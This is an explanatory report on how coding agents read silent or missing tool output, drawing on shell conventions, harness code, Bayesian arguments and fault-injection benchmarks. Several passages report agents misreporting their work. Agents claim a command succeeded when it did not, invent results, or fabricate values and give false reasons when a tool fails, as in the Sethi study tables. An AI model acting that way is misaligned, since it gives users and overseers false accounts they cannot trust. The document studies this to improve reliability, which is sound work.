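# When coding agents read missing feedback as evidence that an action succeeded

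## How a coding agent finds out what its commands did

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands to a computer, usually through a shell, a text interface that runs typed commands and displays their output. The model's only information about the machine is the text its tools return, so it must infer from that text whether each command had its intended effect. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe a run in which an agent built on GPT-5 issued a command to move into a code repository. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was. The agent assumed it was inside the repository and built an entire website in the wrong directory.

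Many times a day, experienced programmers assume a command succeeded because it printed nothing, and they are usually right. The same habit can mislead a coding agent, partly because of what a command can report and how much of that report reaches the model.

### From command to tool result

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Bash tool* describes how its Claude models use a shell. The model writes a request containing a command, such as `ls *.py`, and stops. A program on the developer's side runs the command in a shell and sends the shell's output back to the model in a new message. The model then requests another command or answers the user.

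Engineers call the program around the model the harness. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, defines it as the runtime layer that coordinates tool execution, context management and safety enforcement around the model's reasoning loop. The message a tool call returns is the tool result, and the full record of a run (messages, tool calls and tool results) is its trajectory.

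In Anthropic's setup, the harness keeps one shell open between calls, so a change of directory carries over to the next call. But requests to the model don't include the shell's state. Unless the harness adds the current directory to its messages, the model has to infer it from earlier text, and a wrong guess persists until later output contradicts it.

*Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found that commands to Bash, a widely used shell, made up 56.9% of all tool calls in recorded sessions of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Claude's 158,610 Bash calls averaged 5.62 programs each, and 84.2% of them bundled several programs. Codex's calls averaged 1.53 programs, and 28.7% bundled several. Each call returns a single result for all its programs, so an empty result can leave the model guessing what five or six programs did.

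### Output, errors and exit status

A program that runs in a shell can return standard output, standard error and an exit status. *Quine* (2026), a design for running agents as ordinary Unix processes, defines all three. Standard output carries the program's results, such as the list of files from `ls`. Standard error carries diagnostics such as warnings, progress indicators and error messages. The exit status is a whole number from 0 to 255 that the program returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other value means some kind of failure.

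The exit status is easy to miss because it is not text, and it appears on a person's screen or in a tool result only if someone arranges for it. A status of 0 also doesn't show that a command changed anything. For example, `cd .`, which moves to the current directory, exits with 0 and changes nothing. When a call chains several programs, the shell normally returns the status of only the last one to run, so a failure earlier in a pipe can go unreported.

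The harness determines how much of this the model gets. Anthropic's sample code, presented on the page as a minimal implementation, merges standard error into standard output, prints a unique marker line after each command, and returns the lines before the marker. It never reads the exit status. With this code, the shell command `true`, which always succeeds, and the command `false`, which always fails, would both return an empty string. Anthropic does ask developers on the same page to set an error flag on the tool result when a command fails. A harness that used the sample unchanged would have only the wording of the output as evidence of failure.

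### Why Unix commands are quiet

Silence after a successful command is an old, deliberate convention. *Chapter 1. Philosophy* of Eric Raymond's *The Art of Unix Programming* lists it as the Rule of Silence, which says that a program should print nothing unless it has something unexpected to report. LINFO's *The Rule of Silence* traces the rule to early Unix, when terminals printed slowly and every needless line wasted the user's time. The rule outlasted those terminals partly because Unix programs pass their output to one another through pipes, where a "done!" message would become input to the next program. Users can often get more detail with an option, typically `-v`.

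For some commands, the convention is part of a standard. The Open Group's *mkdir*, the POSIX specification of the command that creates directories, leaves standard output unused, reserves standard error for diagnostic messages, and requires an exit status of 0 when the command has created every directory. A `mkdir` that follows the standard therefore prints no message to confirm success. For `cp`, which copies files, the POSIX Programmer's Manual allows only prompts and diagnostic messages on standard error. `git add`, which marks files for the next commit in the version-control system Git, is also silent by default when it works.

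An exit status doesn't fully describe what a command did. `mkdir -p` exits with 0 even if the directory already existed, so success means only that the directory exists now, not that the command created it or that it is empty. A failed `mkdir` may also have created some of the directories, and an interrupted `cp` may leave a partial copy.

Raymond's list pairs the Rule of Silence with a Rule of Repair, under which a program that must fail should "fail noisily and as soon as possible". Silence therefore indicates success only if the program reports its failures and the report reaches the agent. Some programs also print output when they succeed. *Make is verbose by default*, a section of the GNU Automake manual, notes that `make` normally prints each rule before executing it, and that this output can hide important warnings. If a `make` command that should have compiled a program prints nothing,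 that is a reason to check whether it did, even though empty output is routine for `mkdir`.

### Absent, suppressed and ambiguous feedback

In this report, "missing feedback" means a tool result that does not show whether the intended effect occurred. The result need not be empty, and different causes call for different responses.

Feedback is absent when the command prints nothing or the harness captures nothing. `mkdir build`, for example, prints nothing when it succeeds. *The Silent Data Loss Bug in Agent Shell Tooling* describes a capture failure in gptme, a terminal agent whose shell tool also recognised the end of a command by a marker. The command `printf "yes"` prints no line break, so "yes" and the marker landed on the same line, and the tool discarded that line. Anthropic's sample code drops its marker line in the same way, so by its logic it would lose the same output. In either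 case, the model gets no sign that the command printed anything.

A harness can also return a success status that does not come from the command. In *Agent terminal runs commands but shows no output*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply attributes one such pattern mostly to a stale working directory. After someone has moved, renamed or deleted the project folder, it says, the terminal tool can return empty output, a running time of 0 milliseconds and exit status 0, all of which the reply calls fake. An agent that checked the exit status instead of trusting the empty output would still have wrongly concluded that the command succeeded. An early result with no output may also come from a command that has not finished. Zhu and colleagues note that Codex by default waits about one second for a command, then lets it continue in the background and polls for the rest of the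 output.

Suppressed feedback is output that a command produced but that was then discarded or cut off. In `npm install 2>/dev/null`, the `2>/dev/null` discards anything written to standard error, including error messages. In an agent's trajectory, it is usually the agent that chose to do this, because it wrote the command. Harnesses also cut output to save space in the model's limited context. Anthropic's example function keeps the first 100 lines. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) keeps the first and last 5,000 characters of a long output and states how many it removed from the middle. Keeping both ends is safer because compilers and test runners often print their overall result last. Both harnesses leave a visible notice of the cut, but with `2>/dev/null` only the command shows that output was discarded, so a model that looks only at the result will miss it.

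Ambiguous feedback is complete and accurate but has more than one possible explanation. For example, `find . -name "*.sql"` searches the current directory for database scripts. It prints nothing and exits with 0 both when the project contains none and when the agent runs it in the wrong folder. Capturing more output would not help, because there is no more output. The agent has to check its assumption about where it searched, for instance by running `pwd` to print the current directory.

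### What harnesses put in the place of silence

When a command produces no output, some harnesses send the agent a message that can include a judgement about whether the command worked. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-copied harness, used the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output."

The first half of that message is an inference drawn from the observation in the second half. According to the paper's annotated configuration file, the message appears when a command produces no standard output, and the paper's instructions for adding new commands mention that the parsing logic does not look for a return value. By that description, a command that failed silently would have produced the same message. An agent that believed it would have been relying on a statement of success inserted by the harness, not making its own inference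 from silence.

Yang and colleagues included the message "to enhance clarity", but they did not test it. In their ablations, they removed or altered one part of the interface at a time and measured how many of 300 software tasks the agent solved. These tests covered the editor, the search tool, the file viewer and the handling of past messages. The project's documentation, Princeton NLP's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, lists the message among features its developers found "immensely helpful", but it doesn't report a measurement either.

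The nearest evidence in the paper concerns editing. Yang and colleagues describe file edits made with ordinary shell commands as "silent operations" that models may find confusing. Their own editor displays the changed part of the file after each edit, and without it the share of solved tasks fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. This is at best suggestive evidence that agents read missing feedback as success, because the editor also made multi-line changes easier and rejected edits with syntax errors. Removing that error check alone lowered the share by 3 points. The researchers also counted solved tasks and did not record what the agent believed after a silent edit.

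SWE-agent's error check relies on silence carefully, because its developers made sure that the failures they cared about would produce output. After each edit, the harness runs a code checker, flake8, and keeps the edit only if flake8 prints nothing. The developers chose which errors count, including one for a file that flake8 cannot read. They also merged standard error into the output, so a crash in flake8 would normally print text and block the edit too.

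Later harnesses differ in how they report commands that print nothing. A template for mini-SWE-agent, a smaller successor from the same project, gives the return code and the output in separate fields, without stating whether the command succeeded (notes, *08 miniswe scaffold*). Live-SWE-agent does the same. The code editor Zed turns the exit status into a sentence (source file *terminal_tool.rs*).

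| Harness | Quiet command, exit status 0 | Quiet command, other exit status |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, per Yang and colleagues | "ran successfully" message | the same message |
| Anthropic's sample code | empty text | empty text |
| *Live-SWE-agent* | return code 0, empty output field | the return code, empty output field |
| Zed, per *terminal_tool.rs* | "Command executed successfully." | a message that the command failed, with the code |

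Zed's version is clearly better than SWE-agent's, because a failed command that prints nothing no longer looks successful. Zed also has a separate message for a command that ended without any status. But describing a return code as success or failure can mislead. When a search finds no match, `grep` exits with 1 and `find` exits with 0, so Zed would report that the `grep` command failed and that the `find` command executed successfully. A bare return code avoids the misleading word, but the model must then interpret 1 correctly for each program.

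### Reading silence as success, and errors that resemble it

Suppose an agent tells the user that it ran `cp app.conf /etc/app/` and that the configuration is in place, but the file never arrived. The agent's statement is a false success because it doesn't match the state of the machine, whatever led the agent to make it. The agent may have seen an empty tool result and inferred that the copy worked. It may have invented the result without running the command. It may have continued even though the tool result contained "Permission denied". Or it may have noticed that the file was missing and told the user otherwise.

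A trajectory shows whether the agent issued a command and whether an error message came back, so a reader can use it to detect invented actions and ignored errors. It is much harder to tell whether the agent honestly inferred success from silence or knowingly misreported the result, because the commands, results and final message can be identical in both cases. The model sometimes mentions the missing file in its written reasoning, which can help, but often it does not.

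Zhao and colleagues label the errors behind failed runs, and three of their categories are closely related. A "false premise" is an unverified assumption about the task or environment, "output misreading" is a misinterpretation of what a command printed, and "premature action" is acting before basic verification. The silent change of directory could plausibly go under any of them. "Ignored signal", which means continuing despite contrary evidence, is easier to distinguish, and they track fabricated success separately. They have no category for silence itself, so their counts cannot give its frequency.

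People assigned the final labels afterwards, working from a model's draft. Two annotators read each failed run and agreed well on root causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that they applied the scheme consistently, but it doesn't show why the agent chose its next command. An agent that took the empty result as confirmation leaves the same trajectory as one that ignored it and would have continued its plan whatever came back. To distinguish them, someone has to rerun the agent from the same point with an error message in place of the empty result and see whether the next command changes.

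## When silence is good evidence that a command worked

An agent may be reasoning well when it takes an empty tool result as confirmation that a command worked, depending on how often that command also returns nothing when it fails.

Suppose a command works 60% of the time, and prints nothing in 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures. Out of 100 runs, 60 succeed, 54 of them silently, and 40 fail, 4 of them silently. Of the 58 silent runs, 54 succeeded, so an agent that sees silence can be about 93% confident that the command worked. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, does the same calculation for any numbers:

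P(success | silence) = P(success) × P(silence | success) ÷ [P(success) × P(silence | success) + P(failure) × P(silence | failure)]

The bar means "given", and P(success) is the prior, the probability before the agent sees the result.

If the agent adds `2>/dev/null` and 90% of failures become silent too, then 54 of the 90 silent runs succeeded, which is 60%, the same as the prior. With a 95% prior, silence raises the probability of success to about 99.4% if failures are usually noisy, but leaves it at 95% if 90% of them are silent. An agent that mostly runs easy commands and assumes they worked will be right about 95% of the time even when silence carries no information, so a good record doesn't show that it interprets silence well.

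Silence can also be evidence against success. `make` normally prints the commands it runs. If it were silent in 5% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones, a silent run would lower the probability of success from 60% to 27%.

### How often failures are silent

Those percentages are made up, but *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) reports measurements for file edits. The study took 640 edits to Python files, determined the correct result of each in advance, and then disturbed the files by reindenting code or shifting lines. Exact search-and-replace, which finds the place to edit by quoting the code there, worked in only 17.6% of the disturbed trials, but every failure was visible. After a shift of one line, none of the edits addressed by line number landed correctly, and 99.1% corrupted the file without an error.

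Fuzzy search-and-replace, which accepts near matches, worked in 97.7% of the disturbed trials and failed silently in the other 2.3%. Because every failure was silent, the absence of an error gave the agent no further reason to think an edit had worked. Its only grounds for confidence were the method's overall reliability. When an edit had several parts, silent failures rose to 39%, and the tool still never raised an error.

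With exact matching, by contrast, getting no error is very good evidence that the edit was made in the right place, though not that it was the right edit. This depended on the tool refusing ambiguous matches. When Althoubi let it take the first match, 2% of trials failed silently. The experiment didn't involve an agent, so it doesn't show how agents interpret silence.

### When absence counts as evidence

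Philosophers discuss the same inference under the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the motto is false when three conditions hold: the reasoner is not already certain, the evidence would be more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false, and the reasoner has taken account of everything else they know. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks. Similarly, a lack of error messages is evidence that a command didn't fail, unless `2>/dev/null` discarded them. The reasoner must also have looked for the missing evidence, so a lack of error messages isn't evidence of success if the agent's harness doesn't capture standard error.

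This shows that silence can be evidence, but not how strong that evidence is. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* summarises the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that missing evidence counts strongly against a claim when that evidence would very probably have turned up if the claim were true. Otherwise, on his view, its absence often makes so little difference that ignoring it is harmless.

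Historians face this problem with the argument from silence, which infers that something did not happen because a source does not mention it. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, draws on Timothy McGrew's analysis to ask whether the author would have noticed the event, whether they would have recorded it, and whether the record would have survived. The corresponding questions for a shell command are whether the program would detect a failure, whether it would print a message, and whether the message would reach the model. If each step happens 90% of the time, about 73% of failures produce a visible error. An agent that initially considers success and failure equally likely, and whose successful commands are always silent, can then be 79% confident of success after seeing no output. If each step happens 67% of the time, it can be only about 59% confident.

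An argument from silence is weaker when it depends on a longer chain of links. Milstead examines a Victorian argument that the bishop Papias did not know certain Gospels, because the later historian Eusebius does not report Papias mentioning them. That argument has six links, and each must hold 95% of the time to give the same 79%. An agent is in a similar position when it runs a test script that calls a build tool that calls a compiler.

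Some failures also leave the source unable to report them. Sherlock Holmes inferred from a dog's silence that the dog knew the intruder, but *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) points out that the dog could have been asleep or drugged. Similarly, a program that the operating system kills for using too much memory can't print an error of its own. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) adopts Sanford Goldberg's requirement that enough time must have passed before silence counts as evidence. When Codex moves a slow command to the background, the command may be silent at first because it hasn't yet had time to fail.

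Brewer defends a looser standard for geology, where researchers rarely expect evidence to survive. Brewer argues that geologists are justified in treating a gap in the rock record as evidence because doing so prompts them to test the assumptions behind the inference. This is a reasonable defence of a working assumption, so an agent could carry on as if a silent command had worked while it looked for signs of trouble, but the argument does not justify telling the user that the command worked.

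Brewer describes the geologist Robert Stern's argument that if evidence has survived from before and after a period, evidence from the period itself would probably have survived too. An agent could apply the same reasoning by running a command that is bound to fail, such as `ls` on a made-up filename, before and after a silent command. If both errors come back, the harness was probably passing errors on in between. This test would not detect a `2>/dev/null` attached to the silent command itself.

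### Complete records and the closed-world assumption

Duncan also lists conditions that John Lange drew from historians' manuals in 1966. The document's author must have intended to list every event of the relevant kind and could not have overlooked this one. Databases and logic programs often assume that their records are similarly complete. Under this closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the record counts as false. For example, if a complete staff list doesn't contain a person's name, that person is not on the staff. The programming language Prolog uses a related rule called negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if an exhaustive search finds no proof of it. Systems that use the open-world assumption instead treat a missing statement as unknown.

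An agent that reads silence as success is in effect making a closed-world assumption that any error would appear in the tool result. This may not hold for every command, so the assumption is safest when made locally, one command at a time. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner that used local closed-world assumptions for an early software agent that issued Unix commands. By default, XII treated facts it had no record of as unknown. But `ls -a` lists every file in a directory, so after running it in `/tex`, XII could conclude that any file missing from the list was not in the directory.

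XII's description of `ls -a` also had preconditions, including that the agent was in the right directory and could read it. If the planner had recorded the length of every file in a directory and then compressed one of them, it no longer treated that record as complete. Golden and colleagues gave XII a formal description of each command's effects, and the planner used these to work out which commands give complete information. A language model usually has no such descriptions, so it has to recall or work out which commands give complete results and when an earlier result has gone out of date.

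### Small doubts over many steps

When failures usually produce output, silence slightly raises the chance that a single command worked, but the effect compounds over a long run. Suppose an agent runs ten independent steps, each 95% likely to have worked. The chance that all ten worked is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If all ten were silent, each is about 99.4% likely to have worked, and the chance for all ten rises to about 94%.

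Real steps are often not independent. An agent in the wrong directory, for example, may get most of its later commands wrong. If each step still has a 95% chance of success, this dependence makes a completely clean run more likely than 60%, but makes the bad runs worse because one unnoticed failure spoils many steps. Checking the shared assumption, such as by running `pwd` once, can then be more useful than checking any single command.

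### When a check pays

Let q be the probability that the command failed, given the silence, and r the probability that a check leads to a repair if it did. Let V be the value of success compared with an unnoticed failure, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the agent gets V with probability 1 − q, an average of (1 − q)V. With a check, it also recovers V in the cases where the command failed and the check led to a repair, but it pays c every time. Its average is then (1 − q)V + qrV − c. The check pays when the difference is positive:

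q × r × V > c

This assumes that repairs take no resources and that checks raise no false alarms. If either assumption is false, the threshold is higher. (A similar calculation applies in training, with the reward in place of V.) The table applies the rule to the earlier numbers, with 90% of successes silent and r at 0.8.

| Prior chance of success | Share of failures that are silent | Chance of failure given silence (q) | A check pays if V is more than |
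|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6.9% | 18 times c |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 3.1 times c |
| 95% | 10% | 0.6% | 215 times c |
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 25 times c |

The time and tokens that a check uses (c) vary a lot with the kind of check. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a check that runs as code takes microseconds, while a judgement by another model takes seconds and uses tokens. Althoubi's check of a command's syntax, program name and options took a median of 2.55 milliseconds. For a coding agent, the extra model turn needed to request the check and read the result often uses more time and tokens than the check itself. The agent can avoid that turn by putting the check in the same call as the command.

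The factor r is easy to overlook. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, stress that a check is worth doing only if it can change what the agent does next. They study whether an agent should re-check stored information before acting on it, which is closely related to whether it should trust a silent result. In their example, an agent can use a remembered address unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

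The same holds for a silent `cp data.db backup.db`. If the agent's next step only reads `data.db`, a missing backup does little immediate harm. If the next step is `rm data.db`, the agent should check for the backup first, though even that may not be enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the backup is missing, and the only available check is right 90% of the time. After a pass, there is still about a 0.6% chance that the backup is missing. If losing the data would be more than 172 times as bad as leaving the original in place, the agent should keep the file and skip the check, because even a pass would not justify deleting it.

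### Should agents ever trust silence?

Agents can sometimes trust silence after a command, even though a model can't see inside its harness, many checks are quick, and one missed failure can ruin hours of work.

If `mkdir build` failed unnoticed, the agent would probably find out when `cd build` returned an error. Suppose the failure would waste 30 seconds and a separate check takes 3 seconds. Even with a 5% chance of failure and a silence that carries no information, the check saves only 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 seconds on average, so it isn't worth doing. A check is worth doing before the agent deletes the only copy of eight hours' work, because at the table's 0.6% chance of failure it saves more than two minutes on average.

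Never trusting silence would also undermine many checks. `cmp`, which compares two files, prints nothing when they are identical. An agent that refused to accept this silence as evidence would need a second check to confirm the first. It could ask for the exit status, but harnesses can misreport that too, so at some point the agent has to accept a result it hasn't verified.

Some evidence suggests that checking everything is wasteful. Golden and colleagues report that eliminating redundant information gathering substantially improved their agent's performance. In Wang and colleagues' tests in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, checking everything had an average cost of 1.98, against 1.22 for a method that chose its checks. Task success was almost the same, at 74.6% and 73.9%. The selective method also recorded much less harm, but it let fewer actions proceed (44%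 against 63%), so better-chosen checks may not fully explain the difference. These checks were on remembered facts, so the saving might differ for silent commands.

The rule's weakness is that an agent rarely knows q. Lange had the same worry about historical arguments from silence, because an event may be the only one of its kind, which leaves no similar cases to count. Shell commands are easier to study because a researcher can break a tool on purpose, run it thousands of times, and record how often it fails silently and what the agent does next.

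## Experiments that break an agent's tools

Fault injection means making part of a system fail on purpose to see how the rest responds. Engineers have long done this to hardware and software, and some companies do it to their live services to find weak points before customers do. To test an agent this way, a researcher puts a layer of code between the model and its tools. The layer passes most calls through, but at a chosen call it returns something else, such as a timeout error or a wrong number. The researcher then records what the agent says and does next. Because the researcher chose the fault, they don't have to infer from the trajectory what went wrong.

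A failure is signalled if the tool result contains an error message or an error status, and unsignalled if the result looks like that of a normal call. Researchers often call unsignalled failures "silent", but they usually mean that the tool returned a wrong value in the right format. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, defines a silent error as an incorrect intermediate value. By that definition, a calculator that prints 21 instead of 25 fails silently. Most of these experiments test failures like the calculator's, so they are only indirect evidence of how agents interpret a `cp` that prints nothing.

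In an early study of this kind, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, along with the output of a faulty calculator that had changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the correct answer. The models often copied the wrong answer, even for problems they could solve without a calculator. GPT-3.5, for example, answered only 23% correctly. When the researchers asked it to accept or reject the calculator's output, on an even mix of right and wrong results, it judged 79% correctly. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since guessing would get half of the judgements right, but they suggest that a model can often recognise a bad result when asked to check it, yet use the same result when not asked.

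### Error messages and wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice faults in the middle of longer tasks. The study used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated environments include a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking service. Each environment tracks its own state, so Kraishan could check what the agent had changed. Six models ran every task twice in each of five conditions, one without a fault and four with one. Kraishan also tested a prompt that told agents to make checks, but it did not improve detection. These extra runs brought the total to 1,920 trials.

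Three of the faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the layer altered the returned value, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Each fault fired at most once per trial. In 226 trials the fault never fired, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool, and Kraishan left those trials out.

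A language model scored detection by reading one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, then deciding whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It did not know whether there had been a fault. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error message and 58.8% of the trials with an altered value. They also did so in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of the reactions to altered values would probably have happened anyway. If such unrelated reactions are equally common in every condition, the altered value itself caused a reaction in only about 44% of cases ((58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8)).

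The three kinds of error message produced detection rates within half a point of one another, although they call for different responses. Timeouts and altered values both typically occurred at the second step, so timing doesn't explain the gap in their detection rates. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel and not to the content a tool returns. That is a reasonable reading, but some of the altered values were probably impossible to spot. An agent that has never seen a share price can't tell that it is 20% too high. *SSCBench* (2026) notes more generally that the same injected fault can leave one agent with later evidence of the fault and another with none. A detection rate therefore depends partly on what the agent had a chance to see.

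Kraishan's rates also show that a user can infer little when the agent raises no concern. If 5% of a tool's results contain a wrong value of this kind, a result that the agent uses without complaint still has about a 2.9% chance of being wrong. If the faults came with error messages instead, that chance would be about 0.6%.

Failing to notice a wrong value did little visible damage in this experiment. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with an altered value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. But the match rate doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it still leaves the environment in the correct state. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which injected faults based on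 real production incidents, found that corrupted values spread further in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could track them. About two thirds of those runs still passed.

The detection scores are also limited because they depend on a judgement about language. Kraishan first tried to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that noticed it and explained it away, but the judging model and a human rater agreed poorly on this distinction (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47). Kraishan then asked only whether the agent treated the result as a problem, and agreement was 85.9%, with a kappa of 0.69. The remaining disagreement, about one label in seven, is too small to account for a gap of 32 points but could matter for smaller differences. The scoring also counted an agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it as not noticing.

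The experiment differs from a case of missing feedback in two ways. First, the altered results nearly always contained something. In the few trials where the real result was empty (2 of 374), the layer inserted a placeholder string. Second, the layer changed only the report, so the underlying action still went through. An agent that assumed its command had worked was mistaken only about the value it read. When a `cp` fails quietly, the result looks normal but the action never happened.

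### Reasoning models against their siblings

Kraishan's six models form three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and an instruct model from the same family, which doesn't. Across 450 matched pairs of trials with faults, the reasoning models noticed the fault 9.3 percentage points less often, but were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after it, which Kraishan calls replanning. They recovered, meaning that the run ended in the same state as a fault-free run, about as often as the instruct models (2.4 points lower, with an interval from 9.3 lower to 4.5 higher).

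| Family | Noticed the fault (reasoning / instruct) | Changed the next action (reasoning / instruct) | Recovered (reasoning / instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
| Qwen3 | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model come up with another course of action more than it helps the model check a returned value. A more mundane explanation is that reasoning models may notice more faults in their private deliberation and mention fewer in the reply, so a judge who reads the reply would record a drop in detection. That would also fit the rise in changed actions, since an agent that changes course right after a fault has often noticed something. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

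The result also depends heavily on Qwen, the only family with a reliable difference in replanning. The detection gap for Claude disappears under one reasonable way of analysing the data, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Three pairs of models from 2025 or earlier are not enough to show that reasoning makes agents less observant in general, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a reasoning model will catch more unsignalled failures.

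### Data that should look wrong

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Some of Kraishan's altered values may have been impossible to spot, but ToolMaze's corrupted data is obviously wrong, such as a negative price or a count of ten next to an empty list. The benchmark compares these implicit failures with explicit errors. Some faults last for one call, so retrying fixes them, and others are permanent.

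The researchers measured how often agents responded properly to a fault, by retrying, switching to another tool, or stopping if nothing could work. Across nine models, with a prompt warning that tools might fail, agents recovered from 81% of temporary errors but only 28% of temporary corruptions. They recovered from 38% of permanent errors and 18% of permanent corruptions. On average, the recovery rate was 37 points higher for explicit failures (errors) than for implicit ones (corruptions). Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked. It completed under 6% when one tool returned corrupted data once, even though a second call would have returned good data.

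The problem persists in these models, which are a generation newer than Kraishan's. But ToolMaze scores recovery, and an agent can notice a problem without recovering from it. In one of the paper's case studies, a model recognised that the data was corrupt and carried on anyway. One type of corruption is close to missing feedback after an action, with the tool reporting a booking as complete but giving no confirmation number. The published results pool this type with eight others, so they don't show how agents handled it.

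Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *ToolRobustBench*, with seven models and 15,456 test cases. They disturbed the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tools' output and the runtime environment, and disturbing the tools' output caused the most trouble.

In 750 of the 1,000 tasks in *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), the model has to look up a value, and the tool returns a correct one that differs from what the model would probably answer from memory. Most of the 19 models ignored the returned value in fewer than 6% of these tasks, though Llama 3.1 8B did so in 30%. Their more common mistake was failing to call the tool at all. An agent that rejected every surprising result would catch more of ToolMaze's corrupted data but do badly on *ToolFailBench*, so agents should not simply trust their tools less. Neither test involves missing feedback, but both concern agents'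 default of accepting what a tool returns unless the result itself reports a problem.

### When the requested value is missing

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing missing feedback, because its tool never returns a usable answer. The researchers wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as the balance of a bank account or the stock level of a product, that only a tool could answer. They forced the model to call the tool on its first turn, let it try again on the next two, and returned the same useless result each time. The model then had to decide what to tell the user without having the answer.

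Suppose the user asks for an account balance, and the tool reports success but gives the value as `#Zx!!`. The researchers put each possible answer under one of four labels:

- An honest report withholds the value and says that the tool returned something unreadable.
- An unfaithful refusal also withholds the value but gives a false reason, for example that the model has no access to account balances.
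- A hedged answer passes on a value with a warning that it may be wrong.
- A fabrication presents a value without a warning. The model may have invented the value, copied `#Zx!!` from the result, or read missing data as zero or "none".

The dishonest rate is the share of all trials that end in a fabrication or an unfaithful refusal. Despite its name, the rate doesn't measure intent, so a model that sincerely misread an empty field as zero would count as dishonest.

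The main results are for one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the 688 questions that asked for something the tool's description said it could provide. The researchers set aside the other questions because the model could truthfully have refused them by citing the tool's limits. They used a neutral prompt and a "deployment" prompt that told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The dishonest rate was 10.2% with the neutral prompt and 14.1% with the deployment prompt. Each row of the table covers 86 questions.

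| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest rate, neutral prompt | Dishonest rate, deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value, such as `#Zx!!` | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Response without the needed field | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
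| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate of dishonest answers depends almost entirely on whether the tool signals the failure. With the deployment prompt, none of the 172 signalled failures led to a dishonest answer. This agrees well with Kraishan's result, which came from a different kind of task and a different model.

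Signalling doesn't explain the spread among the other six rows, though. Redacted and corrupted values account for 59 of the 97 dishonest answers under the deployment prompt, while empty and cut-off results together account for 10. Empty and cut-off results swap order under the neutral prompt, so the difference between them probably means little. An empty result, which visibly lacks the answer, misled the model far less than a redacted value, which puts a placeholder in the answer's place. Its effect was much closer to that of an error message.

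This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that agents take any absence of an error as a sign of success. The model usually said so when a tool didn't return a value it needed. The 45.3% fabrication rate for redacted values may also overstate the problem, because it counts replies that the balance is `[REDACTED]`, which few users would mistake for a real balance.

But the result doesn't carry over easily to shell commands. When an agent asks for a balance and gets none, it can easily tell that something is missing, and the empty results could even include a message such as "no rows returned". A successful `cp app.conf /etc/app/` prints nothing, so an agent that runs it has no missing value to notice. The 8.1% for empty results is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent will misread silence after an action, and it is probably too low.

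Some effects went in the same direction in other models. In all three further models tested, fabrication was 6 to 17 points higher with the deployment prompt than with the neutral one. Gemini's dishonest rate reached 24.7% with the prompt that ships with CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. Sethi and colleagues report that this prompt contained the firmest demand for a final answer. They also examined the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. Adding such an instruction helped a good deal.

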